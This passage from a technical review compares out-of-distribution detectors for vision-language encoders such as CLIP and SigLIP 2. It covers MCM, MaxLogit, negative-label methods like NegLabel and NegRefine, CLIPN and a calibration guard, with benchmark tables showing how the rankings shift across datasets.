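The experiments fit this reading. With plants, scenes and textures as the unlisted pictures, the softmax lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 69.1% to 42.7%. With 37 pet breeds as the list, it raised FPR95 from 0.1% to 1.7%. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) reports the same reversal with CLIP. On Caltech-101, a varied set of 101 kinds of object, FPR95 was 38.0% with MaxLogit and 15.3% with MCM. On the pet breeds, it was 0.1% with MaxLogit and 3.0% with MCM. Researchers could easily overlook a difference of two or three points on an easy test next to a gain of 26 points on ImageNet, which most of them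 used as their main test.

Labelled pictures can still improve detection beyond what the names alone achieve. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings of ImageNet pictures and applied Energy to its outputs. This gave an FPR95 of 35.9%, almost seven points lower than MCM with the names alone.

### Seventeen lists of known classes

De la Jara and colleagues tested whether the best detector on ImageNet is also the best on other datasets. They ran seven detectors on CLIP, with each of 17 datasets providing the listed classes, and used the same code and image preprocessing throughout. For most datasets, the unlisted images came from one shared pool, the five near and far collections that OpenOOD v1.5 uses with ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the five detectors that use only the labels, on eight of the datasets.

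| Listed classes | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 97 |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 34 | 27 | 22 | 34 | 95 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 21 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 34 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photos) | 87 | 83 | 68 | 65 | 78 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 98 | 88 | 61 | 22 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 97 | 96 | 40 | 16 |
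| Infograph (infographics) | 90 | 87 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 64 | 56 | 52 | 51 | 68 |

The average leaves out one dataset of textures, because the shared pool contains pictures from the same source.

Of the five detectors that use only the known labels, GL-MCM is the best on ImageNet but nearly the worst on line drawings. Energy accepts almost every unlisted picture on ImageNet but is the best of the five on satellite images and line drawings. The other two detectors use more than the labels: one measures distances to pictures of the known classes, and the other adds WordNet words as negative labels. Their average FPR95s are much lower than those of the five, at 35% and 37%, but their worst results are 96% and 89%. All seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset.

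GL-MCM and MaxLogit have almost the same average, although they differ by 45 points on bird species and 56 on line drawings. Such an average depends mainly on which datasets the researchers included, so a user with a new label list learns little from it.

The shared pool also limits what these figures mean. On CUB-200, most of the unlisted pictures don't show birds, so MaxLogit's 2% shows that it can tell birds from plants and furniture, but not that it could tell an unlisted sparrow from a listed one. The researchers also did not remove every picture that fits a dataset's labels, and they describe these tests as stress tests, not strict tests of new classes.

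### Why birds and ImageNet give opposite rankings

Match level can be split into two parts:

max = (max − mean) + mean

MaxLogit is the sum of two parts. The first is sharpness, which MCM measures at τ = 1, and the second is the average similarity to all the labels, which Energy measures. MaxLogit therefore beats MCM when the average similarity helps to tell listed pictures from unlisted ones, and does worse when it does not. De la Jara and colleagues compared all three scores in a second round of tests that used every available test picture. The table gives their AUROC figures for CLIP, in percent.

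| Listed classes | Sharpness (MCM) | Average similarity (Energy) | Sum of both (MaxLogit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 81.9 | 41.2 | 76.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 91.1 | 49.1 | 88.3 |
| CUB-200 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 98.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 98.4 | 95.0 | 99.9 |
| EuroSAT | 20.2 | 95.9 | 69.3 |

All 200 labels in CUB-200 name birds. A photo of any bird is fairly similar to all of them, while a photo of a sofa is similar to none, so the average similarity can be used to detect birds. MCM subtracts this average, leaving only how clearly one species stands out from the other 199, which can be very little even for a listed bird. This is why MCM's FPR95 in the audit is 23%, compared with 2% for MaxLogit. MSP's FPR95 of 77% probably has the same cause as its error with the sparrow and the sofa, since many of the listed species look alike.

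ImageNet's labels have no common theme, so the average similarity to them carries little information about whether an object is on the list. Its AUROC of 41% means that unlisted pictures usually have a slightly higher average than listed ones, so MCM benefits from subtracting this misleading signal. With a thousand varied labels, an unlisted object is also more likely to fit one of them tolerably well. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of ImageNet's classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Adding labels can therefore change which detector is best for the same pictures.

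Satellite images are the extreme case. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary photographs, and no label such as "forest" or "river" stands out clearly for a satellite image. MCM's AUROC there is 20%, far below the 50% expected by chance, although De la Jara and colleagues describe it as close to chance. This means that four times out of five, an unlisted photograph has a clearer best label than a satellite image that belongs on the list. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 80%, but a user would need examples of unlisted images to know to reverse it.

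Neither part of the score helps much on infographics. All five label-only detectors accept at least 86% of the infographics of unlisted objects, because infographics look so different from the photographs that CLIP's labels usually describe.

This explanation suggests, as a rough rule, that MaxLogit should suit a list with a common theme, such as road vehicles, when most unlisted objects lie outside that theme. MCM should suit a long and varied list. If an unlisted object fits the theme, as a velomobile does when the list consists of vehicles, its average similarity will be about as high as a listed vehicle's, and only sharpness can help flag it.

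### Newer encoders

The second round of tests ran the five label-only detectors on the CLIP model and on similarly sized versions of SigLIP 2 and PE-Core. De la Jara and colleagues counted the six picture styles of one collection as a single dataset, which left 13 datasets. The best detector varied with the encoder on seven of the 13. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Listed classes | CLIP: MaxLogit | CLIP: MCM | SigLIP 2: MaxLogit | SigLIP 2: MCM | PE-Core: MaxLogit | PE-Core: MCM |
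|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 75.7 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 51.1 |
| CUB-200 | 3.0 | 26.1 | 2.0 | 21.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 23.4 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 88.9 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Textures | 64.5 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 35.0 | 45.6 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 53.8 | 44.6 | 40.1 | 50.7 | 42.6 | 37.9 |
| Average of 13 datasets | 41.3 | 48.2 | 31.1 | 47.4 | 27.1 | 36.1 |

On ImageNet, MCM's advantage over MaxLogit shrinks from 15 points with CLIP to less than four with SigLIP 2. MaxLogit has the lowest average FPR95 of the five detectors across the 13 datasets with each of the three encoders, and its average improves much more than MCM's from CLIP to SigLIP 2.

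SigLIP's training may be one reason, because it makes the absolute value of a similarity meaningful, while CLIP's training loss depends only on differences between similarities. SigLIP's yes-or-no probability rises with the cosine similarity, so ranking pictures by their highest probability gives the same order as MaxLogit. But the encoders also differ in their training data, and PE-Core has an even lower average than SigLIP 2, so the audit doesn't establish the cause.

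Despite their averages, all three encoders do poorly on near unlisted objects when the list is long. With ImageNet as the list, MCM accepts 80% of the pictures in the hand-checked NINCO collection with CLIP, 66% with SigLIP 2 and 71% with PE-Core, compared with 28% to 32% of the iNaturalist plant pictures. Ming and colleagues obtained an FPR95 of 5.0% on a near test that involved telling apart similar animals, such as dogs and wolves, but that test had only ten listed classes.

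### Wording and image noise

Lee and colleagues also tested how such detectors respond to changes in the sentences and in the pictures. The score they tested resembles MCM but adds sentences for unlisted things, such as "an unrelated object", so their findings apply to MCM only by analogy.

When the sentences for the listed classes were reworded with synonyms, paraphrases and other sentence structures, AUROC tended to fall more the further the new text embeddings lay from the original ones. The correlation was about −0.42, so distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the results. A user therefore can't reliably tell from the text embeddings alone whether a new wording will lower AUROC, and has to test it on images.

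Some direct evidence suggests that prompt wording affects MCM. Using a larger CLIP model, Ming and colleagues averaged the text embeddings from five templates, including "A blurry photo of a" and "A photo of many", and FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 38.2% to 35.2%. The five templates did slightly better than the 80 that Radford and colleagues had written for naming objects.

MaxLogit and MCM should respond differently to some changes in wording. If a new template moves all the label embeddings by the same vector, a given picture's similarity to every label changes by the same amount (ignoring the rescaling to length one). MCM then stays the same, but MaxLogit shifts, and its old threshold may no longer be right. If a rewording affects only one label, both scores change. For example, replacing "bicycle" with "velocipede" may cause the detector to flag ordinary bicycles.

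Lee and colleagues added several types of noise and blur to the images at increasing severity. AUROC stayed nearly constant for most types, even at high severity, but fell more noticeably for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They conclude that the method is robust to image noise but fragile to changes in text.

That conclusion is too favourable for a detector in use. They degraded the listed and unlisted pictures alike, and AUROC depends only on how the two groups' scores rank against each other. If blur lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change. But a car's detector has a fixed threshold, which its developers might have set on clear pictures, and a bus in fog could then fall below it. Zhang and colleagues had found that ordinary classifiers performed much worse when they had to accept altered pictures of listed objects as well as clean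 ones, which is closer to conditions on the road.

### Combining level and sharpness

Since neither match level nor sharpness works everywhere, a detector could require a picture to be normal on both measures. De la Jara and colleagues built the Complementary Evidence Guard to do this. It can be added to any detector, and calibrating it requires pictures of the known classes.

The program first computes two scores for each picture, L for level and S for sharpness:

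L = z(match level of the whole picture) + z(match level of ten selected patches)

S = z(sharpness of the whole picture) + z(how far one region stands out from the rest)

Here z(·) means that the program subtracts the average over the calibration pictures and divides by their standard deviation, so that both terms count about equally. It then converts L, S and the original detector's score B into percentiles among the calibration pictures. If only 2% of them have a level as low as the new picture's, its percentile for level is 2. The final score is the lowest of the three percentiles:

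guard = min(percentile of B, percentile of L, percentile of S)

Suppose photo B from the first table is at the 70th percentile for MCM and the 60th for sharpness, but at the 1st for level. Its final score is 1, so the guard rejects it at any threshold above 1. Averaging the three would give 44, and the photo would pass. In a real example from the study, a street scene with a bus had a clear best label, "truck", but the match was unusually weak, so the guard rejected it.

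The main test used two sets of ImageNet classes, two sets of tiny photos and the MNIST digits. The table gives FPR95 in percent with CLIP.

| Detector | Five datasets: alone | Five datasets: with guard | ImageNet-1k: alone | ImageNet-1k: with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 40.2 | 30.1 | 72.7 | 54.3 |
| Energy | 68.0 | 32.1 | 97.0 | 56.9 |
| MCM | 42.6 | 30.5 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| GL-MCM | 38.1 | 28.8 | 53.1 | 52.7 |

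With the guard, the choice of detector matters much less, and a bad choice for the task loses only a few points. On CUB-200, the guard lowered MCM's FPR95 from 26% to 4%. But on ImageNet it barely improved on GL-MCM used alone, and more than half of the pictures of unlisted objects still went unflagged.

Any additional test makes a detector more cautious, so the researchers checked whether caution alone explained the gains. When they replaced level and sharpness with random numbers, MCM's FPR95 on the five datasets rose from 42.6% to 54.1%. Using two other summaries of the similarities, their entropy and their variance, raised it to 47.2%. Adding only level lowered it to 32.0%, and adding only sharpness lowered it to 37.5%. Sharpness presumably helps MCM because of the regional term, since MCM already measures the sharpness of the whole picture. These controls are convincing evidence that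 MCM lacks a measure of match level.

The evidence that the guard works in general is weaker. De la Jara and colleagues developed it on smaller samples of the same five datasets, then applied it unchanged to the other two encoders. With MCM, the average improved for both, but five of the ten individual results got worse. For SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-1k, FPR95 rose from 52.1% to 58.5%. Over three versions of SigLIP 2, plain MaxLogit, the simplest score, did best, averaging 32.3%, compared with 33.9% for MaxLogit with the guard and 47.4% for MCM with the guard.

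A milder version of the guard moves the original percentile only a third of the way towards the minimum. In 135 comparisons across nine encoder versions, it improved 110 and never raised FPR95 by more than about one point. The full guard made 55 worse, one of them by 16 points, but its average gain was 5.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the milder version. The researchers chose one third after seeing where the full guard had failed, and they say these results are not independent confirmation.

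The guard also loses part of the appeal of label-only detectors because it needs pictures. The main test used 1,000 to compute the percentiles and reserved another 1,000 for setting a threshold. Nobody has to label them, but someone has to check that they show listed objects and resemble what the camera will see. For rare hazards, 1,000 pictures are also too few. An ordinary frame has about a one in 1,000 chance of scoring below all the calibration pictures on any given one of the three measures. Even at its strictest useful setting, the guard would therefore wrongly flag between about 1,000 and 3,000 of a million ordinary frames. The car in the earlier example could raise at most 50 false alarms if half of its alarms had to be real.

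More calibration pictures would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help when an unlisted object matches a listed label both strongly and sharply. With the list "dog, car, bicycle", a photo of a wolf may fit "dog" nearly as well as a photo of a dog does, and by just as clear a margin over the other two labels. All three percentiles are then normal, so the guard accepts the wolf as a dog. The encoder may well have learned the difference between wolves and dogs from its captions, but the score is computed only from the listed labels, so the picture is never compared with the word "wolf".

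## Does adding names for possible unknowns help?

A detector that has only the names "dog", "car" and "bicycle" accepts a wolf as a dog, and adding the word "wolf" may prevent this. Extra names help a great deal when they include the right one, and much less otherwise. In one recent test, eight encoders accepted on average 78% of the unlisted objects when they had only the listed names, 75% with 5,000 additional WordNet words, and 14% with the unlisted objects' correct names. In practice nobody has these correct names, so researchers look for good guesses.

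Researchers call the added names negative labels. Their only purpose is to give an unlisted object something to match other than the listed names, and the system never returns them as answers.

### The share of similarity that goes to listed names

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, NegLabel. It compares a picture with the n listed names and with M negative labels, and computes

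score = A / (A + B)

A = exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)

B = exp(u₁/τ) + … + exp(u_M/τ)

Here the s values are the picture's cosine similarities to the listed names, the u values are its cosine similarities to the negative labels, and τ is 0.01. The score is the listed names' share of the total exponentiated similarity. If the score is below a threshold, the detector flags the picture as unknown.

Suppose a photo of a wolf has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.28 to the negative label "wolf", and the other names match too poorly to matter. The score is exp(25) / (exp(25) + exp(28)), or about 0.05, so the detector flags the wolf. If "wolf" is missing and the closest remaining negative label has a similarity of only 0.22, the score is about 0.95 and the detector accepts the wolf as a dog.

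The low temperature makes these small differences decisive. At τ = 1 the two scores would be 0.493 and 0.507.

Many poor matches can also lower a picture's score. If a picture matched "dog" with a similarity of 0.25 and each of 10,000 negative labels with a similarity of 0.15, its score would fall to 0.69, even though none of the negative labels fits it.

Summing over all the listed names in A avoids MSP's problem with the song sparrow, because similar listed species all count towards "known". But like MCM, the score still doesn't account for how closely the image matches the names overall.

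A known object will sometimes match a negative label by accident. To limit the effect, Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into groups, score each group and average the scores. With ten groups, one accidental match at 0.28 might lower one group's score to 0.05 and leave the others at 0.95, for an average of 0.86. However, averaging also keeps the score high for an unknown object such as a wolf if "wolf" is the only negative label that fits it. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) tried grouping in *ClusterMine* and saw no improvement.

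### Mining words from WordNet

NegLabel takes its negative labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. A word that describes a listed object would cause false alarms, so NegLabel keeps the words least similar to the listed names. It computes the distance between each candidate word's text embedding and that of every listed name, takes the 5th percentile of these distances for each word, and keeps the 10,000 words with the largest values.

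Jiang and colleagues use the 5th percentile instead of the smallest distance so that one unusual listed name cannot eliminate many useful words. With a thousand listed names, this effectively excludes the 50 or so closest to the candidate word, so a word can be almost a synonym of one listed name and still become a negative label. With a short list such as "dog, car, bicycle", the 5th percentile is close to the smallest distance, so the program tends to discard "wolf" because it is close to "dog".

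Jiang and colleagues support the use of many negative labels with a simple model. In the model, each label matches a picture of a listed object with probability p₁ and a picture of an unlisted one with a higher probability p₂, independently of the other labels. The number of matches among M labels averages M·p, with a standard deviation of √(M·p·(1 − p)), where p is p₁ or p₂. If p₁ is 1% and p₂ is 2%, 100 labels give averages of 1 and 2 matches, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, so the match counts for listed and unlisted objects overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are 10 and 14, so the counts hardly overlap.

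The model depends on p₂ being clearly larger than p₁. This is plausible for a plant when the list contains vehicles, but doubtful for a wolf when the list contains "dog", because words chosen for being unlike "dog" will probably match a wolf about as rarely as they match a dog.

With CLIP and the thousand ImageNet classes, NegLabel reached an FPR95 of 25.4% on the four traditional collections of plants, scenes and textures, compared with the 42.7% that Ming and colleagues had reported for MCM. Many pictures in those collections contain listed objects, so later researchers repeated the comparison on cleaner collections.

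### Known objects that match a negative label

Some words chosen for their distance from the list still fit listed objects. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows an ordinary photo of a daisy whose similarity is 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed African daisy". A photo of a beach matches "beach" at 0.275 and "Costa Rica" at 0.315.

These errors come from CSP (conjugated semantic pool), a 2024 refinement of NegLabel. CSP combines WordNet's adjectives with general nouns such as "creature", "area" and "item" to make broad labels. Each label can fit many unlisted objects, but it can also fit listed ones. For example, a leaf-shaped necklace matched "pinnate-leaved item" slightly better than "necklace".

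NegRefine uses a language model to check whether each negative label is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten listed names most similar to it, and removes those that are. This removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of CSP's labels. Ansari and colleagues did not use WordNet's hierarchy because it has errors, such as placing "African daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it.

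NegRefine also changes the score for pictures that fit a listed name and a negative label at once, such as a bee on a flower. The photo in their example matches "bee" at 0.302 and "tickseed sunflower" at 0.319, but it matches "bee and tickseed sunflower" at 0.344. The program takes the five best listed names and the five best negative labels, joins them into 25 such phrases, and computes

m = max exp(c/τ) / (exp(c/τ) + exp(u/τ))

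where c is the similarity to the joint phrase and u the similarity to the negative label alone. The final score is the NegLabel score plus 2m. In two pictures of listed objects, adding the listed name raised the similarity by 0.048 and 0.062, so m was at least 0.99. In a picture of an unlisted object, it rose by only 0.016, which gives an m of 0.83. That picture's total score could not exceed 2.66, and the threshold was 2.85.

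The table gives FPR95 in percent, using CLIP and the ImageNet classes. "Cleaned sample" means the pictures from older collections that were left after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed those with listed objects. The next part of this section explains CLIPN.

| Method | iNaturalist plants | OpenImage-O | Cleaned sample | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2 | 41.0 | 57.8 | 79.3 | 52.6 |
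| CLIPN | 19.1 | 30.4 | 41.6 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| NegLabel | 1.9 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 68.7 | 35.1 |
| CSP | 1.5 | 28.9 | 38.8 | 68.7 | 34.5 |
| NegRefine | 1.5 | 23.9 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

Negative labels detect nearly all the pictures in the plant collection but miss most of those in NINCO. WordNet has many plant names, including those of the daisies and sunflowers above, so at least one negative label usually fits a photo of an unlisted plant. The average over the four collections therefore depends partly on how many of the unlisted pictures show plants.

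Negative labels also help with unusual styles of picture. When the listed objects came from ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 95.0% on the same four collections. Yang and colleagues found AUROCs below 50% for ordinary classifiers in a similar test. A drawing of a listed object apparently still matches the object's name better than it matches unrelated words. The two tests used different unlisted pictures, though, so the size of the difference is not reliable.

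NegRefine's joint phrases would be a disadvantage on the road. By the usual definition, a picture containing a listed object counts as known, so NegRefine is right to accept the picture of a bee on an unlisted flower. The same rule would favour accepting a frame that shows a listed car with an unlisted mattress in front of it.

### Teaching an encoder what "no dog" means

A system could avoid guessing at unlisted objects if it could tell that a picture shows none of the listed ones. CLIP can't do this with ordinary prompts. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures of dogs with sentences about photos with dogs, without dogs, with cats and without cats, and the similarity scores for all four overlapped.

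CLIPN therefore adds a second text network, a copy of CLIP's trained on negated captions such as "a photo without a dog". CLIP's original two networks stay frozen. For each picture in a batch, training lowers the match with the negated version of its own caption and raises the match with the negated versions of the other captions. An additional loss term pushes the embeddings of each caption and its negation apart. The researchers trained on CC3M for ten epochs. They also made the vectors for the negating words learnable, which usually worked better than fixed phrases.

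For each label k, CLIPN computes the probability that the negated sentence fits better than the ordinary one:

q(k) = exp(s′ₖ/τ) / (exp(sₖ/τ) + exp(s′ₖ/τ))

Here s′ₖ is the picture's similarity to the negated sentence. One rule, "competing to win", finds the best listed label and rejects the picture if q for that label is above 0.5. Another rule, "agreeing to differ", uses all the labels. It computes the probability of an unknown class as

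p(unknown) = 1 − [(1 − q(1))·p(1) + … + (1 − q(n))·p(n)]

and rejects the picture if this is higher than the probability p(k) of every listed label.

The model assigned the cow in this report's first table an 84.4% probability of being a bicycle. If q were 0.7 for all three vehicles, the competing rule would reject the cow, but the agreeing rule would accept it, because the probability of the unknown class would be only 0.7. If q were 0.9, both rules would reject it.

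On the four traditional collections, FPR95 averaged 31.1% with the agreeing rule's score and 38.6% with the competing rule's. Wang and colleagues compare these with MCM's published 42.7%, but their CLIP models were trained on LAION-2B, so some of the difference may come from the encoder.

In Ansari and colleagues' comparison, CLIPN has a slightly lower FPR95 on NINCO than NegLabel and CSP, although it uses no names for unlisted objects. It still wrongly accepts two thirds of NINCO's pictures. Wang and colleagues are unsure whether CLIPN works on specialised images, such as medical and satellite images.

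### Asking a language model for lookalikes

Since WordNet mining favours words far from the list, it is likely to miss the names of lookalikes. EOE (envisioning outlier exposure), a 2024 method, uses a language model to generate categories that might be mistaken for the listed ones. It treats them as negative labels and adds a penalty term to the NegLabel score.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried a simpler variant. They asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close siblings of each ImageNet class, such as related breeds, species or instruments. After removing duplicates and names already on the list, they had about 19,600 negative labels, which they used with the unchanged NegLabel score.

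Fi-ImageNet-1k, described in September 2026, was built from labelling errors in ImageNet's validation set to test such vocabularies. The earlier ReImageNet project relabelled all 50,000 pictures in that set and left 2,597 without any ImageNet class. Its annotators marked 474 of these as showing no listed class and 2,123 as uncertain.

Two annotators who knew all thousand classes then independently examined each of the 2,597 pictures, using its original label, a description from GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also compared the picture with the listed classes that a vision-language encoder ranked closest, and with those that people often confuse with the original label. One picture labelled "electric ray" turned out to show a Denison barb, a different fish. When the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed.

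The annotators accepted a picture as unlisted only if they could give the object a specific name and saw no listed object in the picture. That left 655 pictures covering 522 classes, and 358 of these pictures show a close relative of the class in the original label. Another 962 pictures contained a listed object, and the annotators could not settle on a label for the remaining 980. Even among the 474 pictures marked in ReImageNet as showing no listed class, 197 contained one.

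Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than older tests because people had already mistaken its pictures for listed objects. One strong ImageNet classifier had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO with the best of 21 detectors, but 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The pictures also came from the same collection process as those of listed objects, so a detector is unlikely to tell them apart by style.

### The right names change the result

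Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight encoders with different sets of negative labels. The table gives FPR95 in percent. For each encoder, the "listed names only" column shows the best of seven scores, chosen after the results were known.

| Encoder | Listed names only | WordNet | EOE | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 33.6 |
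| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 21.5 |
| AIMv2 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 15.1 |
| PE-Core | 76.2 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 8.2 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 69.0 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 9.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.5 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 8.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.8 | 74.0 | 66.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 7.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 6.0 |
| Average | 77.8 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

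Adding 5,000 words from WordNet lowers the average by only 3.2 points and makes two encoders worse. Adding the generated siblings lowers it by 19.2 points and beats WordNet with every encoder. Using both is no better on average than using the siblings alone.

The last column uses the names of the 522 unlisted classes as the negative labels. No real user could do this, but it shows the effect of changing only the negative labels, because the pictures, encoder, listed names and formula stay the same. The name "Denison barb" can separate a Denison barb from an electric ray only if the encoder gives their pictures different embeddings. With the correct names, SigLIP 2 accepts only 6% of the unlisted pictures, so its embeddings contain the information the detector needs, but the other vocabularies don't let the detector use it. CLIP's smaller model still accepts a third of the unlisted pictures,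 so its embeddings are probably part of the problem.

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary is the bottleneck. This is well supported, but the 45-point gap between the siblings and the correct names may not be due only to missing names. The list of correct names is also much shorter, and each name on it fits at least one unlisted picture. The siblings include thousands of names that fit no unlisted picture but may match a known object by accident. Such matches lower the scores of known pictures, so the threshold has to fall too. Testing the 19,600 siblings with the 522 correct names added would separate the effect of missing names from that of unnecessary ones.

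Some evidence suggests that adding too many names does harm. The average FPR95 stayed near 59% when the researchers kept 20 to 40 siblings per class, but rose to 60.9% when they kept all of the roughly 74 that ten runs had produced. Combining the siblings with 20,000 WordNet words instead of 5,000 raised the average FPR95 from 58.8% to 62.8%.

EOE's average FPR95 also varied more between runs of the language model, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the siblings. The 70.2% in the table comes from the best of EOE's three prompts, which asks for fine-grained alternatives. The other two prompts gave 78.4% and 83.4%, while using the highest softmax probability without negative labels gave 79.7%.

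### Each vocabulary suits certain unknowns

The siblings work well on Fi-ImageNet-1k but not on unlisted objects of other kinds. The next table gives the average FPR95 over the same eight encoders on several collections. Its "no negative labels" column uses the highest softmax probability. A dash means the collection lacks a correct name for every picture.

| Unlisted pictures | No negative labels | WordNet | Siblings | WordNet and siblings | Correct names |
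|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Places | 58.7 | 47.7 | 73.4 | 63.1 | – |
| Textures | 55.3 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7 | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

On scenes and textures, using the sibling names works worse than using no negative labels. This is probably because a photo of a listed dog also matches the names of similar breeds fairly well, which lowers the scores of known pictures and forces the threshold down. Meanwhile, the name of a dog breed does nothing to help flag a kitchen or a striped surface. Choosing a vocabulary therefore requires knowing roughly what kind of unlisted object will turn up. Using both vocabularies is the safest of these choices, with an average of 46.8% over 13 older collections, but WordNet alone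 does almost as well at 47.2%.

How NegLabel compares with MCM also depends on the listed classes. In their audit of detector rankings, De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's when the listed classes came from ImageNet. It was 6.8 points worse when they came from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos, and 38.4 points worse when they came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

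The mining program chooses nearly the same negative labels for a detector of digits as for one of animals and household objects. Its words for other datasets overlapped with those for ImageNet by 89.5% to 93.0%. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers the unlisted objects well for ImageNet and badly for the other datasets. For MNIST, the known pictures may be as much of a problem. CLIP matches handwritten digits poorly with their names, so one of 10,000 other words can easily fit a picture of a 7 better than "seven" does. Adding more words would not fix that and might make it worse.

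### What happens if the list simply grows?

Miller and colleagues tried to cover missing names by adding more and more WordNet classes to ImageNet's list. They chose classes that shared a grandparent with ImageNet's in the WordNet hierarchy but no parent, so that the new classes were related but not too closely. As the list grew, the encoders named fewer pictures correctly and became worse at separating their correct answers from their errors. Miller and colleagues concluded that using an entire vocabulary of nouns may not be feasible.

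Their experiment measures the harm of extra names more than the benefit. To create unlisted objects, they removed the correct label of each ImageNet picture and added only classes that differed from it, so the longer list never contained the right name. They also treated the added names as possible answers, whereas NegLabel treats a match with an added name as a sign that the object is unknown.

Miller and colleagues tested negative labels separately. They added 2,500 random strings of letters to the list of labels and rejected a picture if one of the strings fitted it best. For SigLIP, this removed 48% of the errors on pictures whose correct label was missing from the list, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 75.7% to 69.0%. For CLIP, it removed 30% of the errors and lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 57.3%.

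Much of this gain is less useful than it looks. With some encoders, the strings mainly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. When the threshold kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%. Still, nonsense strings can evidently provide some of the benefit of negative labels, so researchers who report gains from real words should compare them with random strings.

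Later work agrees that more names are not always better, but it also shows that a large vocabulary does not always fail. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, seven of the eight encoders did best with 5,000 WordNet words or fewer, at most half NegLabel's usual 10,000. Adaloglou and colleagues tested NegLabel with a larger CLIP-style encoder on six collections of unlisted pictures. With 10,000 words, its average FPR95 was 42.2%, worse than MCM's 35.2%, and it beat MCM only on plants. With 40,000 words, its average improved to 35.3%, about the same as MCM's.

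ClusterMine starts from unlabelled pictures of known objects instead of a label list. It groups the pictures by visual similarity and matches each one to the closest word among WordNet's nouns and adjectives, without discarding words close to the known classes. The most common match in each group becomes a known name, and all the other words become negative labels. Its average FPR95 is 25.3%.

Voting probably helps because the known names then come from the encoder's own matches. If the encoder matches most ordinary daisies with "African daisy", that name becomes a known name and no longer causes false alarms. However, the user has to supply pictures that contain only known objects, and a hazard among them could end up with a known name.

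### Objects that nobody has named

Fi-ImageNet-1k tests unlisted objects but provides little evidence about objects the encoders never saw in training. The annotators kept a picture only if they could find a specific name for the object, often using a reverse image search. Objects that people have named and shown on the web are likely to appear in the encoders' training data. The test leaves out the 980 pictures that the annotators couldn't resolve, which may include more unusual objects.

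A new kind of vehicle has no equivalent of the "correct names" column, because nobody could have added its name to the vocabulary in advance. A language model could not suggest the name either if the vehicle was absent from its training data. Even if someone adds the name later, its text embedding may match the pictures as poorly as CLIP's embedding of "anarsa" did, and the encoder would then usually choose another listed name.

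NegLabel might still flag the vehicle even if its name is not among the negative labels. If the vehicle matched a thousand listed names and 10,000 negative labels equally badly, the listed names would hold one eleventh of the total, giving a score of 0.09. A negative label for something similar could also fit better than any listed name. But if the vehicle matched "car" at 0.25 and no negative label above 0.22, NegLabel would accept it with a score of about 0.95, like the wolf.

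The labels in Fi-ImageNet-1k would allow a partial test of which outcome is more common. Researchers could count how often each of the 522 names occurs in a public training collection, then compare FPR95 for common and rare names. If the correct names worked as well for rare objects as for common ones, missing vocabulary would be the main problem for rare objects too, but if they worked much worse, a longer list of names would not be enough.

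## Can a concept-based score react to a hazard missing from its list?

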